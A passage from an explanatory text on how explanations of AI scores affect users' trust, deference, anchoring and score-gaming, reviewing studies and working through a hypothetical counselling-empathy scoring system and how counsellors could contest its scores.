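The explanation of the procedure was also worded reassuringly, describing the adjustment as a correction for "easy/harsh graders". Kizilcec thought that presenting it as a fair way to reduce bias might have been necessary for the positive effect. Few students could have checked a claim about expectation maximization. The raw grades were the only information they could check, for instance by comparing a simple average with the adjusted grade, and seeing the raw grades lowered trust.

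It is unclear whether trust should have fallen. Kizilcec cites earlier work in which 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of the instructor's grade, so a fair number of students on such courses have grounds for complaint. The experiment didn't compare the final grades with an instructor's, so it can't distinguish students who rightly distrusted their grades from those who had overrated their essays.

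### A gauge with and without its words

Springer and Whittaker ran two studies with the E-meter, the gauge that scores the mood of a text by adding up weights for individual words. In the first, 12 students thought aloud while writing at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Half saw each word coloured according to its weight as they typed. The others saw only the gauge until they had finished, then pressed a button to see the colours.

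Half of the students who had only the gauge worked out roughly how it operated. One suspected that it was responding to tone of voice, or that its movements were fake. Another called it inaccurate and untrustworthy, but became more forgiving after seeing the colours. This student had written about a best friend's arrest, and could see from the colours that the words "best friend" had raised the score.

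The colours had the opposite effect on a student who had assumed that the E-meter weighed positive words against negative ones. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," the student said. The theory was nearly right, but seeing the individual weights, some of which look arbitrary, had made the student doubt it.

In the second study, 41 online workers did a similar writing task. Twenty-three saw only the gauge and 18 saw the coloured words too. Afterwards they rated the E-meter's accuracy, how positive their own text was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be. The difference between the last two ratings, ignoring its direction, was the expectation violation, *V*. Springer and Whittaker fitted this equation to the answers:

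perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736*V* − 1.406*H* + 1.057*VH*

*H* is 1 for people who saw the highlighting and 0 for the rest. For people with only the gauge, the terms with *H* vanish and leave 6.991 − 1.736*V*. For people with the highlighting, the equation becomes 5.585 − 0.679*V*. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of highlighting:

effect of highlighting = −1.406 + 1.057*V*

This is zero when *V* = 1.406/1.057, or about 1.33. Below that, highlighting lowers perceived accuracy, and above it, highlighting raises it.

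| Gap between the user's rating and the E-meter's (*V*) | Gauge only | With highlighting | Effect of highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.99 | 5.59 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.91 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.23 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.55 | +1.77 |

The ratings came in whole points, so highlighting lowered perceived accuracy when the gauge was right or one point off, and raised it when the gauge was off by two or more. With only 41 people, the exact point where the effect reverses is uncertain. Perceived accuracy is also narrower than trust. Springer and Whittaker asked about trustworthiness separately, and most answers were moderate.

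The weaker correlation among people who saw highlighting may be the more informative result. Among people who had only the gauge, *V* correlated with perceived accuracy at −0.90. They had almost nothing else to go on, so they called the E-meter accurate if its score matched their own judgment. Among people who saw the highlighted words, the correlation was −0.18, which could be due to chance. They could also consider how the score was produced. One wrote that the E-meter "got several individual things wrong" but did a good job overall, while another complained that it missed the tone of the passage as a whole.

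Springer and Whittaker thought that some users had focused too much on small errors. They explained this with theories of conversation, in which people expect an explanation only when something has gone wrong, so an unneeded explanation can suggest a problem. A simpler reading is that these users had learned from the coloured words how crude the method was. The E-meter's average error was large enough that a plausible score could easily have been luck.

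People rated their own writing after watching the E-meter react to it, so the colours could have changed their opinion of the text, and with it the expectation violation. Kizilcec's measure is better on this problem because students graded their essays before they saw the result. His students also had a course certificate at stake, whereas the online workers spent about 13 minutes on a task with no consequences for them.

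### When the explanation is the surprise

An explanation can also lower trust by revealing that a correct result was close to a guess. In 2011, Lim and Dey tested this in a large controlled study of two applications, one that used location and one that used sound. They varied how certain the applications were and whether they behaved appropriately. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application when it displayed high certainty and worsened them when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty. For example, someone whose phone correctly goes silent in a meeting might trust it less after reading that it was only 55% sure she was in one.

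In all three experiments, the effect of an explanation depended on what the person already thought of the result. An explanation can settle the doubts of someone who gets a puzzling score, but someone who is happy with their score has few doubts to settle and may find new ones. Kizilcec, like Springer and Whittaker, argues that this could account for the mixed results of earlier research, which had seldom separated the two groups.

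Lim and Dey's sample was large, but the other two samples were small, and all three experiments relied on people's reported impressions. They also provide little evidence about repeated use. A counsellor who gets a score every week might stop being surprised by it, or learn which of its errors to expect.

A further problem with the studies of grades and moods is that nobody can assign disappointment at random. Students who overrate their essays may also differ from other students in how readily they trust a grading system. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), avoided this problem by controlling the software's errors. Their 218 participants, acting as evaluators, read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw software's rating of each applicant's suitability, and then gave their own. For three applicants, the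 software's rating agreed with a standard based on the judgements of six graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

Inaccurate ratings raised expectation violation by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and each additional point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplied together, these give a drop in trust of about 0.45 points, which matches the whole difference between accurate and inaccurate ratings (0.44). People trusted the inaccurate ratings less, apparently because those ratings didn't fit their own reading of the CV.

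This is good evidence that errors reduce trust, but weaker evidence that surprise is the reason. Participants answered the questions about surprise and trust at almost the same time, so a general dislike of the software could have affected both answers. Hunsicker and colleagues had also registered a different analysis in advance, and settled on surprise as the central cause only afterwards.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the rating. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to expose the errors. One applicant was fluent in English, for instance, but the chart showed her English counting against her. People who saw the charts felt they understood the software better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), but they were no more surprised by the wrong ratings, and their own ratings stayed closer to the wrong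 ones.

### The average effect

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation, about 0.2, between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied widely between studies, perhaps because explanations reassure some people and unsettle others, though differences in the systems, explanations and questionnaires would also produce this variation.

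Individual experiments often find a clear rise in trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of an optimisation method, which is software that searches for the best settings for a task. The explanations used rules, pictures or ordinary language, and total trust scores rose with all three formats compared with a baseline phase. Part of the rise came from questions about familiarity, which people may gain just by using a system for longer.

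Other reported gains are based on little evidence. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports that average trust in a loan-approval system was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. But only 15 people took part, divided among four versions of the system, so at least one version had no more than three users.

The rise in trust may depend mostly on whether people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding text written by a language model to visual explanations of an AI's decisions raised trust ratings by 0.255 points. A statistical analysis attributed 0.239 of this, or 94%, to a rise in people's ratings of their own understanding, and the rest could have been chance. People were rating how well they felt they understood, and a fluent but false explanation could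 also raise those ratings.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures reliance instead of using questionnaires, citing criticism that people misread the items and that their answers are unreliable and open to bias. It tested counterfactual explanations, which tell the user what would have had to be different for the result to change. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation. Explanations that gave a single value did not clearly increase it, and even ranges had no effect when the researchers hid important features of the case.

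### Trust that follows accuracy

Whether more trust is an improvement depends on how good the system is. Springer and Whittaker cite an earlier experiment in which users rated random outputs as moderately accurate. In another experiment they cite, animations that only seemed to show a system at work made people overconfident in it. Designers could raise trust in either way without making the system more accurate.

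A better goal is *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches how accurate the system is. A person can be calibrated about the system as a whole, for example by knowing that its empathy scores are usually within a point of a trained rater's. She can also be calibrated about individual scores, trusting those that are right and doubting those that are wrong. A questionnaire at the end of a session can capture only her overall opinion. Explanations of single scores are supposed to help her tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, so a test of these explanations has to check whether she trusts the right scores in individual cases.

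One way to do this is to record a person's judgement before and after she sees the software's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), on software that detects attacks on drones, uses two measures of this kind. In plain terms, they are:

reliance on correct advice = wrong first answers she changed to the AI's right one ÷ wrong first answers where the AI was right

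reliance on herself = right first answers she kept ÷ right first answers where the AI was wrong

Suppose a supervisor rates a set of counselling sessions and then sees the software's scores. In ten sessions her score is wrong and the software's is right, and she adopts the software's score in eight. In another ten her score is right and the software's is wrong, but she keeps her own in only three. She therefore corrects eight mistakes and makes seven new ones. She might well still report on a questionnaire that she trusts the software and finds it helpful.

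These calculations need an agreed right answer, and for many constructs there isn't one. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight professional sleep scorers looked for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. They did this without AI, with an AI that only marked suspected arousals, and with a version that also showed its confidence and the signals behind each mark. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the unexplained version at 7.3 and in the explained version at 8.8, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4.

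Eight people are too few to conclude much from the difference between 8.4 and 8.8. But if they did trust the explained AI slightly more than themselves, whether they were right depends on the standard used to judge performance. Kraft and colleagues scored performance against two standards, using F1, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Standard | Experts alone (F1) | Experts with AI (F1) |
|---|---|---|
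| Marks made in routine clinical work, the kind that trained the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Consensus of nine scorers | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The AI improved the experts' scoring when judged by the clinical standard. When experts used the AI to check their finished scoring, their F1 was about 30% higher with explanations than without. When judged by the consensus standard, the AI's help made no difference on average. The AI found 73 of the 76 agreed arousals but also marked 137 others, so about two-thirds of its marks were false. One scorer, who had performed poorly by the same standard, said the AI had marked 95% correctly.

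The consensus is limited because it came largely from the participants themselves and covered only about six hours of recordings. The designers had also set the AI to mark too much rather than too little, assuming experts would remove the false marks. Even so, a clinic can't use a trust rating of 8.8 to decide whether to adopt the system until it has decided what should count as an arousal.

If explanations helped people see when to trust an AI, their decisions should improve. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with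 explanations would beat a random person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the advantage from adding explanations was 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, rejects the assumption that explanations calibrate trust. It cites an experiment in which people seemed to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users do some checking themselves, for instance by asking why a recommendation might be wrong.

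Haag's average doesn't rule out large benefits in particular cases, and the scorers' gains by the clinical standard may be an example. But the average does mean that designers can't take a rise in trust as a sign that people are making better decisions. A fall in trust isn't always a failure, either. In Lim and Dey's experiment, displaying low certainty may have worsened people's impressions of an application that was behaving well. But if the certainty figures were right, the application would often misbehave in similar situations, and that was useful to know.

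Disclosing details gradually can leave errors unnoticed. Kizilcec suggested that a system could explain its procedure to people whose expectations it has violated and make the explanation optional for everyone else, which would spare satisfied users some reading. But a counsellor who gets a flattering 6 for empathy because the software counted her client's words as hers has no reason to ask for an explanation, and her supervisor may have none either. Springer and Whittaker proposed colouring only the words whose effect the E-meter predicts with high confidence in any context. This would probably make the E-meter seem more accurate, but it would leave uncoloured words such as "thrilled", which can cause errors. Springer and Whittaker recognised that the aim should differ with the stakes, and that a doctor may need a display that prompts her to question a prediction.

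A clinic could test whether a display helps supervisors calibrate their trust before adopting it. It could copy sessions that the software has scored correctly and swap the counsellor's and client's labels in the copies, so that the new scores are wrong for a known reason. Supervisors would see a mixture of originals and copies, with or without explanations, and rate their trust in each score. A useful explanation would lower their trust in the scores from the copies and leave their trust in the others about the same. Because average trust would fall, a clinic that looked only at the average would reject the better display.

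## When people defer to a score or change their behaviour to suit it

A supervisor can notice that a score came from swapped speaker labels only if she has an independent view of the session. Bellotti and Edwards assumed people would have such a view when they expected disclosure to improve decisions. But people often accept a system's output over their own judgement without checking it, which is called *deference*. They may also change the behaviour that the system scores.

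### Accepting a label for one's own feelings

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, found that many people do not find it easy to overrule a machine about their own emotions, even though they know more about these than about most things a system might measure. In a survey of 188 people, they found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many respondents expected such systems to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

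In a second study, 64 participants received feedback on their *electrodermal activity*, the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises when a person sweats. One version of the system presented the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", another as a sign of being "stressed", and a third gave no interpretation. Participants' reports of their emotions shifted significantly with the wording. They described how they had tested the system but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

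Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as fear, so the same reading fits both "stressed" and "alert and engaged". A person who sees the label "stressed" and checks it against her memory of the last few minutes will probably remember something that matches, such as an awkward pause. If the screen had shown "alert and engaged", she might have remembered her interest in the task instead, and that label would have seemed right too.

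The study doesn't show whether the labels changed what people felt or only how they described it. It also compared different wordings rather than different explanations, so it can't show whether people would have resisted the label after reading that conductance doesn't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal.

### What it takes to disagree

Experienced counsellors have more to check a score against. For *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors each held a mock session of motivational interviewing and then discussed the report that CORE-MI produced about it. The novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they considered them objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own view of the session.

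In Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?*, Hirsch said a system that labels statements in therapy sessions was about 90% accurate compared with a human expert, and encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagree with it. The sessions used to train the system contained about 840 statements each. If the 90% figure applied to single statements, a report on a session of that length would contain about 84 wrong labels, so even a novice therapist would have many to dispute.

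An experienced counsellor can check a score against *independent knowledge*, meaning knowledge of the session or of counselling that she didn't get from the score. For example, she may remember that the client asked for the advice that the software marked as unrequested. But a novice who is still learning what counts as a reflection can't rely on her own understanding to check whether the software has identified reflections correctly.

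Giving the score a lot of weight isn't always a mistake. Suppose a counsellor has two estimates of a session's empathy, her own judgement *J* and the software's score *S*. If neither is consistently too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination is

estimate = *wS* + (1 − *w*)*J*, with *w* = *e*ⱼ² / (*e*ⱼ² + *e*ₛ²)

where *e*ⱼ and *e*ₛ are the typical sizes of her error and the software's. If the software is typically off by 1 point and a novice by 2, she should give the score a weight of 4/5, or 80%. An expert who is typically off by half a point should give it only 20%. The novices and the experienced counsellors may therefore both have reacted sensibly.

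These error sizes are invented, and few counsellors know how large their own errors are. Experience doesn't guarantee a small error, since therapists' accounts of their sessions can be poor. Hirsch and colleagues recorded which counsellors questioned the scores but not whether they were right to. Some of the experienced counsellors may have just disliked being marked down.

The formula also assumes that the two errors are unrelated, which stops being true if the counsellor reads the score before forming her own judgement.

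### Moving towards a wrong score

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a figure they have just seen. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested whether a score can pull people's behaviour towards it in a similar way. They used a game for two players:

1. An investor has 10 units of money and either keeps them or passes them all to a borrower.
2. If she passes them on, the experimenters triple the amount, so the borrower has 30.
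3. The borrower returns any amount from 0 to 30 and keeps the rest.

The investor profits only if the borrower returns more than 10 units, each worth ten cents. The 566 people who played the borrower were recruited online and answered questions about themselves before the game. A machine-learning model used 12 of their traits to predict whether each would return more than 10 units. The model had been right 63% of the time in an earlier test.

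Bauer and Gill asked borrowers to choose a repayment for each prediction before revealing which was real, to find out how the same person would react to either. In some groups the investor had also seen the prediction, and in others only the borrower had. Further groups got predictions from a rule that imitated human experts' judgements. A comparison group that got no prediction returned 12.15 units on average.

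| Source of the prediction | Repaid if it was "more than 10" | Repaid if it was "10 or less" |
|---|---|---|
| Model, investor saw it too | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model, only borrower saw it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts, investor saw it too | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts, only borrower saw it | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Borrowers shifted their repayments towards the model's prediction, mainly when it was wrong. Bauer and Gill classified borrowers as generous or selfish using a survey question about returning favours. When the investor had also seen the prediction, generous borrowers wrongly predicted to be selfish returned 9.49 units, compared with 13.73 for generous borrowers without a prediction. Selfish borrowers wrongly predicted to be generous returned 12.46 units, compared with 9.41 for selfish borrowers without a prediction. Correct predictions had no clear effect, perhaps because those borrowers were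 already behaving roughly as predicted.

As a result, the model's predictions were 19.4% more accurate when both borrowers and investors saw them than in the comparison group. A company that compared its scores with people's later behaviour would take this accuracy as evidence that the scores were valid, although the scores had caused some of the behaviour they predicted.

Bauer and Gill think borrowers use the prediction as a starting point for guessing what others expect of them, then adjust too little from it or mostly remember experiences that fit it. Borrowers without a prediction thought investors expected 12.56 units back. When only the borrowers saw a prediction of "10 or less", they guessed 9.14. The investors hadn't seen the prediction, so it couldn't have lowered their expectations. The borrowers must have got the lower figure from the prediction.

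If the investor had seen the low prediction and invested anyway, borrowers guessed that she expected only 5.79 units back. Bauer and Gill call this *moral wiggle room*. A borrower can tell herself that someone who ignored a bad score doesn't mind a small repayment. When the low prediction came from experts, borrowers' guesses fell almost as far, to 6.37 units, but borrowers still returned 12.03. They believed that investors thought experts were more accurate than the model, so they may have seen investing against the experts' advice as a kindness worth rewarding.

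In the full sample, the effect of a prediction that only the borrower saw was statistically weak, though it was clearer among people whom the model had misjudged. The survey question used to identify those people was only 63% accurate. Participants also chose a repayment for each of the two predictions, which may have encouraged them to make the amounts differ. Still, they moved towards a wrong prediction even though Bauer and Gill had told them in general terms what kind of model it was and how it worked. Similarly, a counsellor might conclude that a 3 for empathy was good enough if her supervisor saw the score and said nothing.

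### Evaluators with a score in front of them

In an asynchronous video interview, job applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues compared applicants who expected a human evaluator with applicants who expected an AI. Some of those who expected an AI also read a short explanation of what the AI would assess, how and why.

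In the main experiment, which had 466 participants, those who expected an AI evaluator and received no explanation of it reported more stress than those who expected a human. They also admitted to more *deceptive impression management*, such as inventing achievements or passing off other people's experiences as their own. Among participants who received the explanation, both measures were about the same as in the human-evaluator group.

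Lakhiwal and colleagues repeated the comparison with 398 applicants for a real two-hour job that paid $50. The first two rows of the table show distances, in standard deviations, from the average applicant. For the third row, outside raters read a writing sample from each applicant, watched the interview and judged how much the applicant had made up or exaggerated.

| | Human | Human, with account | AI | AI, with account |
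|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in stress during the interview | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Deception the applicants admitted | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Deception the raters suspected (1 to 7) | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.05 |

The account made a clear difference only for the AI, probably because applicants have a fair idea of what a human interviewer wants. Deception was low in every group. Applicants' average answer to the questions about it was 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most denied inventing anything. The raters' suspicions followed the same pattern as the applicants' admissions, which makes it less likely that the groups differed only in their willingness to admit deception.

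In another experiment, Lakhiwal and colleagues had evaluators judge the interviews with or without the AI's scores. Evaluators who saw the scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores did not distinguish honest applicants from deceptive ones. This limited how much applicants' better understanding of the process could improve the evaluations.

Anchoring also hides disagreement. If a supervisor's own judgement of a session would be *J*, the score is *S*, and she moves a share *a* of the way towards it, the rating she reports is

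*J* + *a*(*S* − *J*)

Suppose the supervisor would have given the session a 5, the software gives it a 3 and *a* is 0.6. She reports 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 3.8. Her rating is now 0.8 from the software's instead of 2, and the clinic may treat it as a second opinion that roughly confirms the score. The counsellor loses her best evidence for challenging the score, and the supervisor may not know that she would have supported a challenge.

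### Raising the score without changing the construct

The interview platform computes a score called "affinity" from facial movements such as raised eyebrows. According to the platform, the score measures politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation. In the main experiment, applicants who expected a human evaluator averaged 56.8 out of 100, as did those who expected an AI and had an explanation of it. Those who expected an AI but had no explanation averaged 61.4, even though they admitted the most deception and the score is supposed to include trustworthiness.

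These group averages don't show that the individual liars scored highest. Applicants who expected a machine may have smiled more out of nerves or because they thought smiling would help. If they smiled to raise the score, they were *gaming* it, which means changing an indicator to get a better score without changing the construct.

An E-meter user who has seen the weights can gain 18 points by mentioning a friend's party, however she feels. With the invented weights used earlier, "I was tired" gives a mood of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, or 45 on the gauge. "I was tired after my friend's party" adds 0.6 for "friend" and 0.5 for "party", which makes 0.8, or 63. The weights came from people who mentioned friends and parties because these were part of their day, not to move a gauge. Once users choose words for their effect on the score, those words no longer indicate mood in the same way. Economists and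 statisticians call this problem *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

People who change their behaviour to suit an indicator may be improving their work or just gaming the score. A counsellor who learns that unrequested advice lowers her score may start asking permission before she gives any, which probably makes her a better counsellor. Another may learn that "it sounds like" raises the score and begin every sentence with it. Both counsellors' scores would rise. A clinic can tell improvement from gaming only with evidence that doesn't come from the same indicators, such as clients' own ratings of whether they felt understood. If scores rise after the clinic publishes the indicators but clients notice no difference, the counsellors have probably learned to raise their scores without counselling any better.

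People who can't see the indicators guess what they are, so hiding them may not stop people changing their behaviour to suit the score. *Experience and Adaptation in AI-mediated Hiring Systems* (January 2026) examined AI interviews using online discussions, a survey of more than 150 people and 17 interviews. Without guidance on the criteria, participants made up theories about how the system reached its decisions, and this speculation often made their stress worse. The appendix by Lakhiwal and colleagues repeats a comment from the magazine *Fortune* that students were becoming "more mechanical" to give the AI what they thought it wanted.

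Rahman points out in *The Invisible Cage* that most research on how people adapt to outside evaluations concerns criteria they can see. People align their behaviour with such criteria to win resources, recognition and opportunities. Rahman spent more than three years studying freelancers who had the same reasons to adapt, but whose platform used an opaque evaluation algorithm.

The interview experiments support disclosing the construct and the general method before the interview, but leave open what would happen if applicants also knew the exact indicators. One version of the account described how the AI compared applicants with hundreds of earlier interviews and scored their communication skills, body language and personality, but it didn't list the facial movements behind the score. Applicants who know the construct can try to demonstrate it, but if they also knew that raised cheeks add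 points, they could simply smile. Applicants need the indicators to challenge a score, so the safest time to reveal them may be after the interview. This won't work for counsellors, because they will record another session the next week and could change their behaviour to suit the indicators.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

In experiments on medical diagnosis and on factual questions, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed bar charts to people evaluating job applicants. Those who saw the charts stayed closer to the software's wrong ratings, although explanations should help evaluators spot bad scores.

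An average can conceal this. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *p*. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by *r* percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by *s*, people's accuracy changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept its output, whether that output is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, so the explanation looks helpful even though it hasn't improved anyone's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the same explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, and if the AI is right less often than that, accuracy falls. Even when average accuracy rises, the counsellors whom the software misjudges don't benefit. An experiment therefore has to include wrong outputs and report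 the results for them separately.

In the experiments on factual questions, links to sources worked better than explanations. They increased reliance on correct answers somewhat less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. A source lets the reader check the answer against something the AI didn't write. Users can check a counselling score against the recording in the same way.

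A correct score can also come with a wrong explanation. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) describes this case as largely neglected by research. A counsellor may deserve a score of 3 because she interrupted the client, while the report attributes the score to her asking too many questions. If she trusts the report because the score seems fair, she will try to ask fewer questions and keep interrupting.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

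One remedy for anchoring is to hide the score until the supervisor has written down her own. In the earlier example, this would preserve her 5, and the clinic could see that she and the software disagreed by 2 points. She could still change the 5 to a 3 afterwards, but the change would be on record and someone could ask about it.

The timing of advice doesn't always have the same effect. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) studied people deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It compared advice shown during the decision with advice shown at a different point, and concluded that no single arrangement suits every case. Writing down a judgement before seeing the score also takes time. A supervisor with forty sessions to review may enter a quick guess just to reach the score, instead of making a considered judgement.

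Designers can slow people down in other ways. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six kinds of support in an experiment where 108 people made decisions about managing diabetes. Two were explanations, in words or pictures, and four were devices meant to make users think, including questions from the AI and displays of its confidence. Text explanations, confidence levels and a display of performance all improved the accuracy of their decisions. So explanations and devices that prompt thinking can both help, and the results don't support replacing one with the other.

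Many remedies for over-reliance make people use the AI less overall. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several on people who received advice from a language model. The remedies significantly reduced over-reliance, but most also reduced useful reliance. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved people's choice of when to follow it, and only on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants' confidence also rose more after they wrongly chose whether to rely on the model than after they chose correctly.

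The supervisor who corrected eight mistakes and made seven new ones shows why relying less on scores may not help. Suppose a warning makes her more sceptical, so that she accepts five of the ten scores that would correct her and four of the ten that would mislead her. She now makes three fewer new mistakes but also three fewer corrections, so her net gain is still one session. A clinic that counted only the wrong scores she accepted would see a fall from seven to four and conclude that the warning had worked.

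Pooled results give no reason to expect much from explanations alone. Haag found that explanations added little to an AI's advice, and that there was no significant difference between types of explanation, whether they showed the weight of each feature, similar examples, or what would have changed the result. On average, people working with an AI also do no better than whichever of the two does better alone.

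Learning the right answer afterwards may matter more. Across published experiments, people given explanations tended to do better than either they or the AI did alone if they also found out whether the AI had been right. Without that feedback, they tended to do worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The evidence is tentative because it compares different experiments rather than people assigned to get feedback or not. But it makes sense that people need to see an AI make mistakes before they can learn which explanations tend to come with them.

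Nobody can look up the correct empathy score for a session, so a clinic could have a trained rater score a few sessions each month without seeing the software's scores, then show supervisors where the rater's scores, the software's and their own differed. The rater would sometimes be wrong too, but over a year each supervisor would get a rough estimate of her own typical error and the software's, which she could use to decide how much weight a score deserves.

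## How users can disagree with a measure and correct it

A supervisor who has learned where the software tends to go wrong still needs a way to put a score right. Bellotti and Edwards treated this as a question of control and proposed three strategies, depending on how much doubt there is about what the user wants:

1. If there is only slight doubt, the system acts and gives the user an effective way to correct the result.
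2. If there is significant doubt, the system shows what it is about to do and waits for the user to confirm it.
3. If there is no real basis for an inference, the system lists the available options and the user chooses.

Their example was AutoCorrect, the Microsoft Word feature that changes people's spelling as they type. They accepted that it is usually right, so letting people correct it afterwards is a sensible default. But it infuriated people because they found it hard to stop and its mistakes hard to undo. It also never asked for confirmation or offered a choice when its guess was poor, so people had to deal with the same unwanted change again and again.

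An empathy measure needs all three strategies. If a transcribed word is almost certainly right, the software can keep it and let the counsellor change it later. If the software can't identify the counsellor's voice, it should play a few seconds of each voice and let her pick hers before it scores anything. For a session unlike any it was trained on, such as one held through an interpreter, it should offer to leave the session unscored or send it to a human rater.

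A designer can estimate when a question is worth the interruption. If answering it takes *a* seconds, finding and repairing a mistake takes *c* seconds, and the software is wrong with probability *p*, asking saves time when

*a* < *pc*

If a question takes the user 5 seconds to answer and a mistake takes 120 seconds to repair, the software should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 4% (5/120). This threshold doesn't account for mistakes that nobody notices, which are a further reason to ask.

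A typist using AutoCorrect knows which word she meant, and nobody else has a stake in it. Scores are different, because a counsellor who confirms that a remark "wasn't advice" is best placed to say what it meant but also has a stake in the score. Designers of analytics therefore have to decide who may correct, confirm or choose, as well as when.

### What the disagreement is about

A counsellor who calls her score wrong may mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence and a different repair.

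| What is wrong | Her complaint | What could settle it | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | "I never said that" | The recording | The transcript |
| The label | "That was a reflection, not a question" | The definition, and a second rater | The label on one line |
| Missing context | "The client was drunk" | Her notes, or a colleague who knows the case | The treatment of this session |
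| The indicator | "Counting questions tells you little about empathy" | A comparison with clients' own ratings | The measure, for everyone |
| The construct | "Nobody should put a number on this" | A decision by the people responsible | Whether to score it at all |

An interface that only lets her edit the transcript addresses only the first row. If she objects to the indicator itself, she can't express that by correcting transcripts.

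Some educational software makes similar distinctions, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) describes systems that split a judgement about a student into a claim ("you are at level II"), the data behind it, and a warrant, the reasoning that connects them. In one of these systems, a student can object to the data because the answer key was wrong, or to the warrant because it is false. Someone can also add a rebuttal, such as that a visually impaired student took the test in the standard print size. None of these options lets a student dispute whether the software should estimate their ability at all, so a student with that objection has to tell a person.

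### From a misheard sentence to a new score

The invented decision tree from earlier shows how a correction would work. It labelled a session "low" because the counsellor made 14 reflections and asked 20 questions (0.7 reflections per question), and gave unrequested advice four times.

1. The counsellor opens the four lines labelled as advice and plays the recording of each.
2. One line in the transcript reads "You sure ought to cut down". She had said "You're sure you ought to cut down", repeating what the client had just told her. In another, the client was quoting his mother ("You should just ring him"), and the software had given his words to the counsellor.
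3. She corrects the wording and the speaker. The system keeps the old version beside the new one, and a colleague listens to both passages and agrees with her.
4. The software labels the corrected lines again. One becomes a reflection and the other no longer counts as hers. She now has 15 reflections to 20 questions, or 0.75, and two pieces of advice.
5. The software runs the tree again. Her ratio is still below 1, but she gave advice fewer than three times, so the label changes to "medium".
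6. The system replaces the old label everywhere it went, including averages and her supervisor's report, and notifies anyone who opened it.

The fifth step requires the same model version as before. If a language model scores the whole transcript, the clinic should run both the old and corrected versions several times.

This procedure can bias the score in the counsellor's favour. She checked only the lines that counted against her, and she has no reason to check whether one of her 14 reflections was really the client's remark. Suppose the software makes ten equally important labelling errors in a session, five in her favour and five against her, which cancel out. If she corrects only the five against her, the labels become more accurate but the score becomes less accurate, because all the remaining errors favour her. The colleague in the third step could counter this bias by also checking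 some of the lines that helped her.

Suppose the transcript has no errors, but the client arrived drunk. The counsellor stopped asking open questions because he couldn't follow them, kept her sentences short and told him four times not to drive home. The software correctly counts four pieces of unrequested advice and labels the session "low". Many supervisors would say she handled the session well, but she has no error to correct in the transcript or the count.

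She needs somewhere to explain this, and someone with the power to act on it. The supervisor could exclude the session from her average or rate it herself. If clients often come to this clinic drunk, a note on each session is a poor solution, and the clinic should reconsider whether the measure suits its work.

### Contestability

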